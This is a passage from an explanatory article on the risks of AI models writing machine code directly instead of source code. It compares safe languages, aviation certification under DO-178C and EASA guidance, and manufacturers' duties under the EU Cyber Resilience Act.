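Seemann takes a position between these. He sees software engineering as making falsifiable predictions about a program and checking them quickly, and reading code as only one way to do this. He used to object that having AI test AI-written code leads to an endless chain of checks, but now sees no inherent barrier to a process in which no person writes or reviews code.

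Seemann also warns that in test-driven development, where programmers write each test before the code, the most common mistake is failing to think of a necessary test. This is a good argument for keeping the source code. An engineer who sees `a + b` in the source will think of trying two large numbers, while someone who has only version B's bytes must get that idea from the specification or experience.

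### Source code for most of the program

A sensible compromise is for AI to write source code in a safe language, for a compiler to translate it, and for AI to write machine code directly only in small parts where speed matters a great deal. A safe language is one that rules out whole classes of mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. Rust, which Bun's team chose, is the best-known example that also runs fast. An AI might write the midpoint function in it like this:

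```rust
fn midpoint(a: u32, b: u32) -> u32 {
    ((a as u64 + b as u64) / 2) as u32
}
```

The function converts both numbers to 64 bits before adding them, so the sum can't overflow. A reviewer can easily see this. On an x86-64 processor, a compiler can translate the function into five instructions, one fewer than version A. If the AI had written `(a + b) / 2`, a Rust program built with overflow checks would stop with an error at the first sum of 2³² or more, while version B keeps running with a wrong answer.

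C is riskier, even with a correct compiler. Yang and colleagues mention a case from Google's Native Client, a system for running machine code safely in a browser. Its developers tidied up some C code and accidentally introduced a shift of a 32-bit number by 32 places. The C standard doesn't define the result of that shift, so the compiler was free to remove the safety check that depended on it, even though the source code still appeared to contain the check.

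The compromise often gives up little speed. Suppose machine code written directly by an AI ran 20% faster than compiled code, and a program spent 80% of its time in one short routine. Writing only that routine directly would make the whole program about 15% faster, compared with 20% if the AI wrote all of it directly. The compromise would lose more of the gain in a program that spreads its time evenly over a million lines, but nobody has shown that AI-written machine code would be 20% faster across such a program.

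In exchange, people keep most of what they would lose with a binary, including static analysis and the chance to study the code after an accident. They can also compile the code with two unrelated compilers and compare the results, which is a good check for compiler bugs because unrelated compilers rarely have the same ones. None of this helps unless the binary was built from the source code they keep. If an AI patches the binary and leaves the source code unchanged, the two will no longer match.

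The parts of a program best suited to direct machine code are short, do one well-defined job and have a full specification. Arithmetic for cryptography meets all three conditions, and the timing problem is another reason to avoid a compiler there. The team should keep a plain version of each such routine in the source code, both as the reference for an equivalence check and as a fallback if the fast version turns out to be faulty or the program has to run on a new processor.

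This arrangement still depends on the compiler, so testers should run their tests on the finished binary. Shavit also predicts that AI-written source code will itself become unreadable, and this arrangement doesn't prevent that. A company can set rules for how its AI writes code and reject code that breaks them, if it is willing to give up some speed.

### Aircraft software

Aviation already has rules for machine code that can't be traced to source code. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for aircraft software. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) recognises the standard as a way to meet European requirements. A company may propose another method, but it must provide an equivalent level of safety and EASA must approve it.

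The strictest rules apply to Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must trace its code to detailed requirements and show that tests based on those requirements exercise all of it. If "a compiler, linker, or other means" adds machine code that they can't trace directly to a line of source code, they must separately verify that this code is correct. The previous edition of the standard mentioned only compilers, according to LDRA's *Object Code Verification and Objective A7-9*. The newer wording could plausibly cover an AI.

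Compilers add such code fairly often. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools and services for aircraft software, gives the example of checks that a position in a list is valid. It describes two ways to find the additions. Developers can compile samples of every construct they plan to use and examine the results. This takes a lot of work, but they don't have to repeat it unless they change the compiler, settings or coding rules. Or they can examine the finished machine code, and do so again after every change. Neither the standard nor its official commentary explains how to verify the additions once developers find them.

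None of the machine code in an AI-written binary could be traced to source code. Developers couldn't analyse the AI once and reuse the result, because it has no fixed way of translating each construct. They would have to examine every instruction, and start again whenever the AI rewrote the program. Measuring test coverage would be easier, since the standard allows developers to measure it on machine code. But Rapita Systems stresses that full coverage doesn't show that code is correct.

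Developers might try disassembling the binary and submitting the assembly as source code, since the standard allows source code to be in assembly. They would still have to trace that code to requirements. Romanski explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that the lowest level of requirements must be detailed enough for someone to write the software directly from them. For version A, a sentence about AND, XOR and a shift would be enough. For a whole flight-control program, people would have to write and check requirements almost as detailed as the source code they had hoped to avoid.

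Proof may be a better route. EASA also recognises a formal methods supplement to DO-178C, so a company could propose a short AI-written routine with a proof like those in s2n-bignum. The company would have to persuade EASA that the specification and the processor model were right.

Recent guidance hasn't changed this much. EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, but they mainly concern machine learning that operates in aviation systems, not AI that writes conventional software. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the rules will cover generative AI later. Another standard for AI in aviation, ED-324, was due at the end of 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) from ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical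 systems.

A more relevant paper, which EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities, proposes that an AI tool may not need formal approval, known as qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output without that check, the paper says the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Qualifying an AI that writes machine code would be hard. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) notes that AI's results are probabilistic, while the qualification process is designed for predictable tools, and concludes that a person must stay involved until the standard changes. For now, a company would do better to verify each binary than to seek approval for the AI that wrote it.

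### Who answers for a binary that nobody has read?

Outside aviation, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for nearly all hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to other devices or networks. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the duty to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July 2026 and may add guidance on how the Act overlaps with the EU's AI Act.

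The Act places these duties on manufacturers. The definition in Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* includes anyone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A company that sells an AI-written binary therefore can't pass its duties on to the AI. The Act doesn't list source code among the technical documents a manufacturer must prepare, so binaries without it could be legal, but several duties would be harder to meet:

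| Duty | Difficulty with an AI-written binary |
|---|---|
| List the software components in the product | The AI may have reproduced part of a library from memory, with its faults, and no list would show it |
| Fix vulnerabilities without delay, separately from new features where feasible | If the AI rewrites the whole binary, someone has to show that nothing else changed |
| Test and review the product's security regularly | Tests work as usual, but reviewers have only a disassembly or an AI's translation |
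| Describe the design and how the parts fit together | Someone has to write the description and confirm that it matches the bytes |

Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. An unreadable binary could meet that condition too easily, because people know of fewer faults in code they can't examine. The manufacturer must assess the product's risks, and that assessment ought to include the risk of selling a program that nobody has been able to inspect.

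A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72. The final report, due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, must describe the vulnerability, its severity and its effects. An engineer with the source code and its history can often find the cause of a fault within these deadlines. A company with only the binary would depend on how well an AI could explain it.

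Individuals may have to answer for the software too. In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), Seemann cites James Robert Liang, a Volkswagen engineer whom an American court sent to prison for his part in the company's emissions scandal. People wrote Volkswagen's software, but the case is relevant to anyone who relies on tests alone. The software detected when a car was in an official emissions test and made it run more cleanly until the test ended, so the cars passed while polluting far more on the road.

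Seemann expects companies to accept the risk anyway. He compares them to drivers who use Tesla's self-driving system in Denmark, where the traffic authority approved it in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible.
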